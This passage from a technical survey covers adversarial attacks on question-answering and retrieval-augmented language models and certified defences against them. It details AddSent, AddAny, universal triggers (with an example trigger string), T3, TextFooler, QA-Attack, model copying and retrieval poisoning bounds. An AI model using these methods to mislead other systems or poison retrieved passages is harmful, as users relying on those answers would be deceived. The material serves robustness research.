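A model that withstands an attack limited to 100 queries might fail against one allowed 10,000, even if both attacks have the same limit of five changed words. A fair comparison needs to report both the query limit and the word limit. It should also distinguish a cap on queries from an average, since attacks that stop at their first success use few queries on easy questions. Queries to other models, such as those that suggest synonyms or measure perplexity, do not usually count towards the limit, but they still take time and money.

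### Proving that no permitted edit works

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. With a precisely stated budget, it is sometimes possible to prove that there is nothing to find. If B(C) is the set of permitted passages, a certificate of robustness for question q is a proof that

F(q, C') = F(q, C) for every C' in B(C)

The proof covers all attacks within the perturbation budget, however many times they query the model. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can hold even when the answer is wrong. A stronger guarantee requires every output to be correct.

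The set B(C) must be fixed in advance. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues looked up synonyms again after every replacement, so one edit could change which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues defined the allowed substitutes from the original text partly to avoid this.

Their proof uses interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network. If "good" has the vector (2, 1) and its only permitted substitute, "fine", has (1, 3), the first number must lie between 1 and 2, and the second between 1 and 3. The method uses these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest values that each later part of the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest for any other label, no combination of substitutes can change the result. The ranges also include vectors such as (2, 3), which belong to neither word, so a failed proof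 does not mean that a successful attack exists.

Jia and colleagues trained models to make these ranges narrow. Their best model for classifying film reviews as positive or negative was provably correct on every permitted version of a review for 74.2% of the reviews tested. A search-based attack reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the share of reviews it classifies correctly in every permitted version is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than 3 hours. Accuracy on unedited reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for normal training.

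Earlier certificates covered models that were small by today's standards. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended them to BERT with randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs. The method makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If the winning output leads by enough votes, a few edits to the text cannot change the result.

*CluCERT* applies the same idea to GPT-3.5. It keeps s of the n words in a text at random and replaces the rest with similar words. If the attacker has changed d words, the chance that at least one of them is among those kept is

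Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

If an attacker changes one word of a 20-word text and two words are kept, Δ is 10%. The attack can then move each answer's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points, so a lead of more than 20 points is safe. If the attacker changes three words, the lead must exceed 57 points to be safe.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the certificates covered an average of 1.16 changed words. Even this figure may be too high, because the proof assumes that two altered copies are identical if the words kept are the same. The experiments fill the gaps with synonyms of the removed words, which the attacker may have changed, so the copies can differ even when the kept words match. The figure also applies to a shortened text, after a language model has removed the words it rated less important.

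### Certificates for question answering

Certificates for open questions have mostly dealt with systems that retrieve several passages and give them to a language model. Their budget limits how many passages the attacker controls, but places no limit on what those passages say. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, define robustness as a minimum score τ that holds for every permitted attack:

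M(r', a) ≥ τ for every possible response r'

Here M scores the response against the reference answer a. For multiple-choice questions, the system answers from each passage separately and takes a vote. If the attacker controls one of ten passages and the other nine vote six to three for the correct answer, the attacker can only make the vote six to four, so the correct answer is certain to win.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should be the same vote. The system extracts keywords from each response, keeps those that appear often enough and prompts the model to answer from them. One bad passage can affect only keywords near the cut-off, so a program can try every set of keywords that might be kept and check the resulting answers.

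Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions against an attacker who controls one of ten passages. They tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each on 100 questions from each dataset.

Some newer guarantees cover only part of the process:

- Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, discard documents that lead to contradictory answers. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the remaining set is very likely to contain none of theirs, provided that there are enough documents and the contradiction detector rarely errs. With eight genuine documents, it must wrongly report a contradiction between two of them less than 6.25% of the time, and this tolerance shrinks as the number of documents grows.
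- Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, prove a limit on how far bad passages can shift the vector that represents the retrieved text. A small shift could still change the answer. In tests with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the attacker got the chosen answer 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%, but these are experimental results and not guarantees.
- *Lumos* (2025) describes a certificate for multiple-choice medical questions with a supplied context. It draws the questions at random from a database, so it concerns typical performance and not the worst edit an attacker could find.

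None of these methods certifies open answers against synonym replacement in a single passage. Voting across passages requires more than one passage. A proof for a span-picking model would have to show that the correct span scores higher than every other span under every permitted edit, and a 120-word passage has 7,260 possible spans.

A fault in the budget also affects any certificate based on it. If the permitted substitutes for "Richard" include "William", a proof that the answer never changes would show that the model's answer does not depend on who the passage says is ruler.

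## Attacks that add text to the passage

An attacker who adds text leaves every original word in place, so the passage still supports the gold answer unless the new text contradicts it. Jia and Liang built four such attacks in 2017. AddSent and AddOneSent add a grammatical distractor sentence, while AddAny and AddCommon add ten words that make no sense together.

### AddSent, step by step

AddSent works from the question. One of Jia and Liang's examples is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

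The program first alters the question so that a statement answering the new version will not answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with the nearest word in vector space that has the same part of speech. If it finds nothing to change, it skips the question.

Next it picks a fake answer of the same type as the gold answer. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly kinds of name and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each. For example, if the gold answer is a person's name, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". In the ABC example, the software recognised the gold answer only as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

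About 50 handwritten rules then turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rule that applies here changes "What X does Y?" to "The X of [answer] does Y".

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original question | What ABC division handles domestic television distribution? |
| Altered question | What NBC division handles foreign television distribution? |
| Fake answer | Central Park |
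| Statement | The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. |

The rules often produce clumsy sentences, so five crowdworkers each edit the statement independently, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the gold answer. This leaves at most five sentences. AddSent adds to the end of the passage whichever sentence produces the worst answer from the victim model, while AddOneSent adds one at random.

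An added sentence can still contradict the passage if a replacement word is too close in meaning to the original. Jia and Liang checked 100 added sentences that had caused an ensemble of BiDAF models to answer incorrectly, and found one such contradiction, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". In a sample of 100 successful sentences, 75 changed a name, 33 used an antonym and 17 changed a number or date, and some did more than one of these.

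Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the end of the passage because the first sentence of a paragraph usually introduces its topic, and a sentence added in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary, but it had a large effect when they later tried to train models to resist the attack.

### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny doesn't try to write a sentence. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common words in a standard collection of English texts, and then improves the string one word at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, running the victim model on each version. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1:

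E[F1] = Σₐ P(a | q, C + s) × F1(a, g)

The sum is over every answer a that the model could give, P is the model's probability for each answer, s is the added string, and g is the gold answer.

Expected F1 can fall even when the model's answer stays the same. Suppose the model gives "John Elway" a probability of 80%, "Elway" 10% and wrong answers 10%. Expected F1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.87. If a new word lowers "John Elway" to 60% and raises the wrong answers to 30%, expected F1 falls to about 0.67. The model still answers "John Elway", so its actual F1 is still 1.

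The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions and stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the gold answer. If the first three passes fail, AddAny starts four more random strings and works on all five at once. For a question of 11 words, the search needs at most 310 model runs per pass for one string, and about 5,600 in total.

The added text is gibberish that contains many words from the question. Nizar and Kobren (2020) give an example from a version of the attack in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*. The question asks which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre", and the added string is "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main". A BERT model that had correctly named the Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre answered "land main" after the string was added.

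AddCommon runs the same search but uses only the common words, so comparing it with AddAny gives an idea of how much damage the question's own words do.

### What the attacks did to the models of 2017

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set, because AddAny and AddCommon were too slow to run on the full set. They developed the attacks on four models: single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, another span-picking model. The table gives average F1 in per cent.

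| Model | Unedited | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

Across the four models, average F1 fell from 75.7% to 31.3% under AddSent and to 6.7% under AddAny. AddCommon lowered F1 far less than AddAny, which suggests that the question's own words caused much of the drop under AddAny. Ensembles gave some protection against AddCommon, but the BiDAF ensemble did slightly worse than the single BiDAF model under AddAny.

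Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. They could not run AddAny on these because the output probabilities of some were not available. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The models that did best on unedited passages were not always the most robust. ReasoNet, in its ensemble version, had the highest original score, 81.1%, but fell to 39.4%. Mnemonic Reader, as a single model, fell from 78.5% to 46.6%, the highest score under attack. Jia and Liang suggest that it was better at connecting distant parts of a passage, and so could gather more evidence for the right answer.

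The sixteen models averaged 46.6% under AddOneSent, about ten points higher than under AddSent. Part of this gap arises because AddSent takes the worst result of up to five attempts, which also counts errors unrelated to the added sentence. A reader who makes a random mistake on 5% of passages would make at least one in five attempts 23% of the time. Jia and Liang therefore consider AddOneSent the fairer test of human readers.

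Under AddSent, 96.6% of the four main models' new errors came from the added sentence. BiDAF sometimes returned very long answers because it predicts the start and end of a span separately, so only one of them could fall in the added sentence. In 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest gold answer in the development set. Match-LSTM avoided this only because its developers had set a maximum answer length.

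The models were more likely to still answer correctly when the passage used the question's own wording. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. This fits the idea that the models mainly matched words, since the added sentence would have less of an advantage if the real answer sentence already matched the question closely.

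### Transfer between models

An attacker may be able to design the added text to fool one model and then use it against another. Jia and Liang tested this by running each of their four main models on the passages that AddSent and AddAny had produced for the other three.

AddSent's examples transferred well between models. F1 averaged 36.1% over the twelve pairs of different models, only about five points higher than when AddSent chose its sentences for the model under test. Transferred examples also lowered F1 more than AddOneSent's randomly chosen sentences did, so a sentence that caused one model to answer wrongly was more likely to do the same to another.

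AddAny's examples transferred poorly between models. The same average F1 was 51.0% on strings built for a different model, compared with 6.7% when the search ran on the model under test. The BiDAF ensemble scored 60.9% on strings built for the single Match-LSTM model, but 2.7% on strings built for the ensemble itself. The best transfer was from the BiDAF ensemble to the single BiDAF model, whose F1 fell to 25.0%. AddAny's search apparently exploits quirks of a particular model, while AddSent exploits a weakness the models shared.

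### Attacking through a copy of the victim

AddAny needs probabilities that a commercial service may not provide. Nizar and Kobren therefore trained a copy of the victim model and ran the search on the copy, to which they had full access.

They made the copy by asking the victim questions and using its answers as training data. The questions did not have to make sense. The program picked random words from a Wikipedia paragraph, put a question word in front and added a question mark, producing questions such as "By 3D the became that released the cause total lexicon, the was Doom networks?" The victim was a BERT model with an F1 of 89.9% on the 1,000 test questions. With as many queries as SQuAD's training set has questions, the copy reached 83.6%. A second copy, trained on passages of random words, reached 75.8%.

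The attacker queries the victim many times to build the copy, but only has to do this once, and can then attack any number of passages without running the victim again. A limit on queries per question would not cover the queries used to build the copy.

At first the attack transferred badly. Plain AddAny cut the better copy's F1 to 9.7%, but the same strings left the victim at 68.3%. The search stops once the copy's top answer is completely wrong, and the right answer may still be a close second. A small difference between copy and victim is then enough to save the victim. Nizar and Kobren therefore made the search continue until none of the copy's k most probable answers shares a word with the gold answer:

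max F1(a, g) = 0 over the k most probable answers a

With this change, the victim's F1 fell to 42.4%. The quality of the copy also mattered, since the victim's F1 was 52.2% when the strings were built on the copy trained on random words.

For comparison, AddSent without its crowdworkers reduced the same victim's F1 to 53.2%. When Nizar and Kobren ran plain AddAny directly on the victim, using its probabilities, F1 fell to 5.9%. Attacking through a copy therefore lowered F1 more than this version of AddSent did, but much less than running AddAny directly did.

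The two methods often succeeded on different questions. Nizar and Kobren count 606 failures for their attack and 538 for AddSent, with 404 in common, so at least one attack worked on 740 questions. These counts fit answers that missed an exact match. They cannot be answers with an F1 of 0, as Nizar and Kobren describe them, because if 606 of 1,000 answers had scored 0, average F1 could be no higher than 39.4%, and they report 42.4%. The victim model had already missed an exact match on 182 of the 740 questions before any attack, so the two attacks together spoiled 558 of the 818 answers that it originally got exactly right.

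The copying method worked less well on SQuAD 2.0, where the copy reached an F1 of only 57.9%. The victim model could return "no answer" and did so for most of the nonsense questions, which left little useful data for training the copy.

### Retraining on distractor sentences

An obvious defence is to show the model distractor sentences during training. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on SQuAD's training set, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost, and trained BiDAF on both the original and altered passages. Its F1 rose from 34.8% to 70.4% under AddSent and fell by less than one point on unedited passages.

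They then tested a modified attack, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". Against this version, the retrained model scored 39.2%, only slightly better than the 34.3% of a model with no such training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

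Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, measured how much each shortcut contributed. Their training method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor sentence at a random place in the passage. Its fake answer is a gold answer of the same type from another training question. They tested a stronger model related to BiDAF, with distractor examples making up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 in per cent.

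| Training data | Unedited | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random place | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The shortcut based on position had a much larger effect. Moving the sentence from the end to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. A model trained with the sentence always at the start had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8% when the test sentence was at the start and 60.2% when it was at the end.

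With varied training examples, the model did about equally well wherever the distractor sentence was placed. Some of the remaining weakness came from antonyms, so Wang and Bansal gave the model two extra signals for each word in the question and passage, showing whether the other text contained a synonym or an antonym of it. This raised F1 under AddSent to 78.9% and recovered nearly all of the loss on unedited passages. The signals made little difference without distractor training, probably because they were rarely useful on ordinary SQuAD passages.

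All of these tests used AddSent or close variants of it. They show that the retrained model no longer relied on the position of the added sentence or on a few familiar names. They do not show that it could withstand AddAny or a search that adapts to the retrained model.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained ELECTRA-base, a model similar in size to BERT, on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples. Exact match rose from 68.9% to 88.4% under AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on unedited passages. These results need caution because they report training on 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the number of questions in SQuAD's development set. Both tests use questions from that set, so if the model was trained on it, the model may have seen some of the answers before the test.

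Larger models were less vulnerable to distractor sentences, even without special training. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on SQuAD 1.1 with AddSentDiverse's distractor sentences. F1 fell from 87.1% to 32.5% for BERT, from 93.7% to 46.4% for DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, and from 89.6% to 68.0% for GPT-3.5 with three worked examples in its prompt. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used a harder test, with questions that require several facts and four fake paragraphs added to the text. GPT-4's F1 fell from 91.1% to 77.0%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old.

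### Universal triggers

AddSent and AddAny prepare new text for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string that would produce the same wrong answer when added to many passages. Once someone has found such a string, anyone can use it without access to the model by pasting it into a web page.

In their targeted attack, Wallace and colleagues chose one answer for each of four question types, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where". They fixed each answer inside a string of about ten tokens and used a search to choose the tokens around it. The string for "where" questions was "; : ' where new york may area where they", and they placed it at the start of every passage.

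The search uses gradients, so it needs full access to a model. It begins with a filler word such as "the" in every free position and adds the string to a batch of passages. It measures the loss L, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the start and end of the target answer. For each position i, it looks for the word vector e' in the vocabulary that minimises

(e' − eᵢ) · ∇L

where eᵢ is the vector of the current word and ∇L is the average gradient of the loss at that position. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the attacker swapped the words. If the gradient is (1, −2) and a new word's vector differs from the old one by (1, 1), the estimate is 1 − 2 = −1, so the swap should help the attacker.

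This estimate scores the entire vocabulary without running the model on each word, but it is rough because it assumes that the loss changes linearly between two words that may be far apart. The search therefore runs the model on the 20 most promising words for each position. It keeps the five best strings at every stage because the best first word may depend on what follows.

Wallace and colleagues built the strings on 2,000 questions held out from SQuAD's training data and tested them on the development set. Their attack success rate is the share of all questions of a given type for which the model returned exactly the target answer, whether or not its original answer was right. The table shows this rate in per cent for BiDAF, the model they used in the search, and for two other models attacked with the same strings. It also shows the rate when they added only the target answer.

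| Question type | Questions | BiDAF, target answer only | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet, full trigger | BiDAF with ELMo, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

The surrounding words clearly mattered, most of all for "why" questions. The triggers transferred unevenly to the version of BiDAF with ELMo, a newer kind of word vector. The "why" trigger worked better there than on the model it was built for, while the "who" and "where" triggers almost failed.

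The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues obtained it on the ELMo model with a trigger they had shortened by removing words and checking the effect on that same model. The figure therefore does not measure how often a trigger succeeds when it is transferred without further access to the victim model.

The triggers also showed how little of the question the models used. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "where?", BiDAF returned the target answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of "why" questions. The trigger supplied the type of answer the question word called for, such as a place for "where". Changing the target answer made little difference. On full questions, the "where" trigger succeeded 49.2% of the time with "los angeles" as the target, slightly more often than with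 "new york".

The success of some triggers depended on their position in the passage. Wallace and colleagues built a second set of triggers using two BiDAF models together. In that set, moving the "who" trigger from the start of the passage to the end cut its success rate from 34.4% to 13.5%, but the "why" trigger did slightly better at the end.

Simple checks can detect an irregular string like this, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out. The paper looks for triggers that read more naturally, but its experiments are on sentiment analysis.

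### T3

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) adds a readable sentence to the passage, as AddSent does, but finds its words by gradient search, as in universal triggers. It builds a separate sentence for each question and is designed to make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen.

T3 uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to turn a sentence into vectors and then back into the same sentence. A small change to the vectors gives a slightly different sentence. Because the vectors can vary continuously, the attacker can use gradients to search among them, then turn the result back into words. The autoencoder follows the sentence's grammatical structure, starting from the main verb and working outwards, which helps keep the new sentence grammatical.

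One example uses a passage about *Doctor Who*, which says that Jonathan Powell of the BBC suspended production in 1989. The question is "Who ended the series in 1989?" T3 turns this into a statement with the target answer in it, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." That would contradict the passage, so it serves only as a starting point. The encoder turns it into a vector z, and the search looks for a change δ that minimises

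‖δ‖ + c × f(z + δ)

The first part keeps the change small, and the constant c sets how much weight the attack gets. The function f measures how far the victim is from giving the target answer. It adds up two terms, one for the start of the answer and one for the end:

max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

If the target's first word has a logit of 3 and the highest logit among the other words is 5, the term is 2. It reaches 0 when the two logits are equal and keeps falling until the target's logit is higher by κ, a safety margin. In this example, the search produced the sentence "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model answered "Donald Trump".

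Wang and colleagues try to avoid contradictions by requiring that the new sentence share no words with the answer sentence. This is a crude test, because two sentences can contradict each other without sharing any words. For the question of who served Tesla his dinner, T3 produced "Donald Trump serves her supper", where only "her" makes it clear that the sentence is about someone else.

T3 has two versions. T3(Sent) changes a single vector for the whole sentence, while T3(Word) changes a vector for each word. Changing each word's vector gives the search more freedom but produces worse English, such as "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump." When people compared pairs of sentences from the question-answering attacks, they preferred the one from T3(Sent) 69.5% of the time.

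Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions as Jia and Liang. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model returned exactly the target answer.

| Victim model | Universal trigger | T3(Sent) | T3(Word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.4 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| BiDAF | 21.2 | 53.3 | 71.2 |

T3 had a considerable advantage in this comparison because it ran a new search on the victim model for each question, while a universal trigger has to work across questions.

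T3 can also target a position in the added sentence and let the search choose the words there. This is closer to an untargeted attack. It lowered BERT's standard F1 score from 88.6% to 33.2%, while T3 with a fixed answer lowered it to 47.3% and AddSent lowered it to 52.6%.

The starting sentence made a large difference to the position attack, for much the same reason that AddAny beat AddCommon. The attack left BERT at 33.2% when it started from the question's words, 55.2% when it started from a copy of the answer sentence with a changed answer, and 74.4% when it started from a random sentence. In TASA, Cao and colleagues later had more success with false copies of the answer sentence.

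The position of the added sentence mattered less than it had for the retrained models. In a test on a second BERT model, F1 was 36.3% with T3(Word)'s sentences at the start of the passage, 43.4% with them in the middle and 36.4% with them at the end.

That second BERT model had the same design as the one used in the search, and transfer was much weaker between different designs. Sentences that T3(Word) built on BiDAF with the position attack lowered BERT's score to 57.6%. AddSent, which needs no gradients, lowered it further.

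## Attacks that replace words in the passage

Replacing words adds no sentence for a reader to notice, but it can damage the evidence for the gold answer. Most of these attacks rank the words by importance, propose substitutes for the highest-ranked ones, and keep the substitutes that move the model furthest from its answer. Researchers developed this scheme for classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative, and later adapted it to question answering.

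### TextFooler

The best-known version is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It ranks words by deletion scoring. For a text X with the original label Y, the importance score of a word w is

I(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w)

TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the original label. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. For example, if deleting "dull" from a review cuts the probability of "negative" from 80% to 30% and raises "positive" from 20% to 70%, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. TextFooler leaves common function words, such as "the" and "when", out of the ranking.

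The attack then works down the list of words, starting with the most important. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), the possible substitutes for each word are its 50 nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. In that paper's experiments, a substitute had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, and the edited sentence had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.878 to the original sentence.

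TextFooler runs the model on every version that passes these checks. If any version changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The edits accumulate until the label changes or no words remain. The search is greedy, meaning it never undoes an earlier choice.

Word-replacement attacks differ mainly in where they get their substitutes. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to generate words that fit the sentence. BERT-Attack generates 48 candidates for each word.

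### Moving the scheme to question answering

Unlike a classifier, which reads one text and returns one label, a question-answering model reads a question and a passage and may return any of thousands of spans. Anyone adapting a classifier attack therefore has to decide which text to edit, which span's probability to track, and how wrong an answer must be for the attack to count as successful.

Li and colleagues adapted TextFooler to edit only the passage, for comparison with their own QA-Attack. In their one-sentence description of the change, they mention removing the questions, presumably only from the text open to editing, since the victim model still needs the question to produce an answer. They do not mention protecting the gold answer, a step Cao and colleagues had added in their adaptation.

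A much fuller account comes from Boreshban, Mirbostani and colleagues (2023), in *RobustQA*, a software toolkit that adapts classifier attacks to question answering. Their version of TextFooler edits the question and leaves the passage alone, so its results bear only indirectly on passage attacks. The method of adaptation would work for either text. It gives each word two importance scores, for the start and the end of the answer span, though the experiments used only the start. An edit succeeds if F1 falls by more than 90% of its original value:

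(F1 before − F1 after) / F1 before > 0.9

Shortening the answer "John Elway" to "Elway" lowers F1 by only a third, so the attack continues. This rule avoids counting a small change in the answer's boundaries as a successful attack. It cannot be applied when the original F1 is 0, because that would mean dividing by 0.

The toolkit's authors adapted nine attacks and published results for six. Besides TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, these are:

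- Genetic, which keeps a population of edited texts and combines the best ones over several generations.
- SememePSO, which chooses substitutes that share basic units of meaning with the original word and searches among them with particle swarm optimisation, a method in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far.
- DeepWordBug, which misspells important words.

The table shows their effect on BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, across 1,000 SQuAD 1.1 questions. The success rate is the share of all 1,000 questions on which the attack succeeded. F1 before the attacks was 72.3%.

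| Attack on the question | Success rate (%) | F1 after (%) | Model runs per question | Words changed (%) | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 23.0 | 59.1 | 86 | 15 | 0.84 |
| PWWS | 37.7 | 50.8 | 61 | 16 | 0.79 |
| Genetic | 71.0 | 23.2 | 1,715 | 22 | 0.76 |
| SememePSO | 63.9 | 30.3 | 106 | 19 | 0.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 17.2 | 91 | 32 | 0.83 |
| DeepWordBug | 48.4 | 40.7 | 15 | 37 | 0.55 |

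BERT-Attack lowered the model's score the most, but it changed about twice as many words as TextFooler. The genetic search needed nearly 19 times as many model runs as BERT-Attack and succeeded less often. The model's score before the attacks was low compared with the 88.5% that Li and colleagues report for the smaller BERT-base on the same dataset, so something in the test set-up probably reduced it.

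Some of these successes come from questions that no longer make sense. SememePSO turned a question about which high-maintenance part Tesla's motor did not require into "what in maintenance percentage did tesla's ac motor not call?", which few people could answer. PWWS, by contrast, preserved the meaning when it changed "main performer" to "principal performer". The toolkit also includes an adapted sentence-level attack, SCPN, which paraphrases text to fit a chosen grammatical structure, but Boreshban and colleagues give no results for it.

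### How QA-Attack ranks words

QA-Attack edits only the passage. It combines two measures of importance, attention and deletion, because either can miss a word that matters.

For attention, it uses the network from UnifiedQA, the version of T5 trained on several question formats. At each layer, the network computes a vector uᵢ for the token it is updating and a vector vⱼ for each token it might draw on. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

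weight(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / √h) / Σₘ exp(uᵢ · vₘ / √h)

where h is the length of the vectors. The attack uses the weights among the question and passage tokens, as well as those between the answer being generated and the input. It averages them over all layers and over the parallel attention calculations, called heads, within each layer. It then discards the scores for the question's words.

Li and colleagues also cite UnifiedQA as the source of their T5 victim, so an attacker targeting T5 appears to have the victim's own attention weights, or very similar ones. The weights come from a different model when the victim is BERT.

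A word can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. The deletion score measures the effect directly:

Iᵢ = log P(a | q, C) − log P(a | q, C without cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is word i of the passage, and a is the answer. If deleting a word halves the probability of the answer, the score is log 2, or 0.69, whatever the starting probability. Deletion can underrate words that state a repeated fact. If a passage states a fact twice, removing either mention may barely change the answer's probability, even though the model relies on the fact.

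QA-Attack normalises the two sets of scores separately, adds them for each word and selects the five words with the highest totals. The table shows how this might work for the Super Bowl question. All the numbers are invented, including the model's initial probability of 87% for "John Elway". The paper does not specify how QA-Attack normalises the scores, so the example rescales each set to run from 0 for the lowest of the five to 1 for the highest.

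| Word | Average attention | Rescaled | Probability after deletion | Deletion score | Rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXXIII | 1.6% | 1.00 | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 38 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 45% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Peyton | 1.2% | 0.67 | 98% | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| record | 0.6% | 0.17 | 70% | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Broncos | 0.4% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If the words were ranked by deletion alone, "38" would come first and "Peyton" last. Including attention in the ranking moves "XXXIII" to first and "Peyton" to third, even though deleting "Peyton" makes the model more confident of the right answer.

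The printed algorithm differs from this description in two ways. It takes the absolute value of the change caused by deletion, so "Peyton" would score 0.12 and rank above "Broncos" on that measure. It also joins the two lists of scores with the set union symbol, although according to the text the attack adds them.

### From the ranking to an edited passage

The attack hides each of the top five words in turn and asks BERT for the two most likely replacements. With one replacement per passage, that makes ten candidates. It discards any on which the model still returns a, and for the rest it computes

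gap = L(answer to edited passage) − L(answer to original passage)

where L is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer. The candidate with the largest gap becomes the perturbed passage.

To continue the invented example, suppose that the model answers "Peyton Manning" with 60% probability when "XXXIII" is changed to "50", and with 45% probability when "38" is changed to "37". The gaps are log 0.60 − log 0.87 = −0.37 and log 0.45 − log 0.87 = −0.66, so the attack changes "XXXIII". That edit also removes evidence for the right answer, which the algorithm does not prevent.

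The original answer's log-probability is the same for every candidate, so the rule amounts to choosing the wrong answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. For answers of several words, Li and colleagues combine the scores of the individual words. If they add log-probabilities, each extra word can only lower the total, so the rule favours short wrong answers.

Besides the runs for deletion scoring, the search needs only 10 runs to test the candidates and one pass through the attention network. If no candidate changes the answer, the printed algorithm returns an empty result, and the paper does not explain how such failures count toward the scores.

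It is also unclear how many words the attack changes. The printed algorithm starts each candidate from the original passage and replaces a single word, whereas TextFooler builds each edit on the previous ones. But according to the paper's text, the attack typically modifies five words, and both published examples change five. The reported modification rate on SQuAD 1.1, 7.24%, matches neither one word nor five, since it is about ten words in an average passage of 137 tokens. The difference affects the perturbation budget and the size of the search. If the attack replaces all five words at once, it chooses from 32 possible passages instead of ten.

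### Words that fit but do not match

BERT can suggest replacements because its training included hiding words and predicting them from the text on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Given a sentence with a blank, it estimates

P(w | the words around the blank)

for every word w in its vocabulary. This tends to produce words with the right part of speech and ending, and it takes account of the context. A fixed list of synonyms for "bank" might offer "shore" in an article about finance, while BERT would probably suggest a financial term.

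However, the probability measures how well a word fits the gap, and an antonym may fit as well as a synonym. In "she resigned ___ the election", both "before" and "after" are likely. The hidden word is not in the input, so the model has no direct information about which meaning to preserve. It can also replace one Norman ruler with another, as in the Normandy example.

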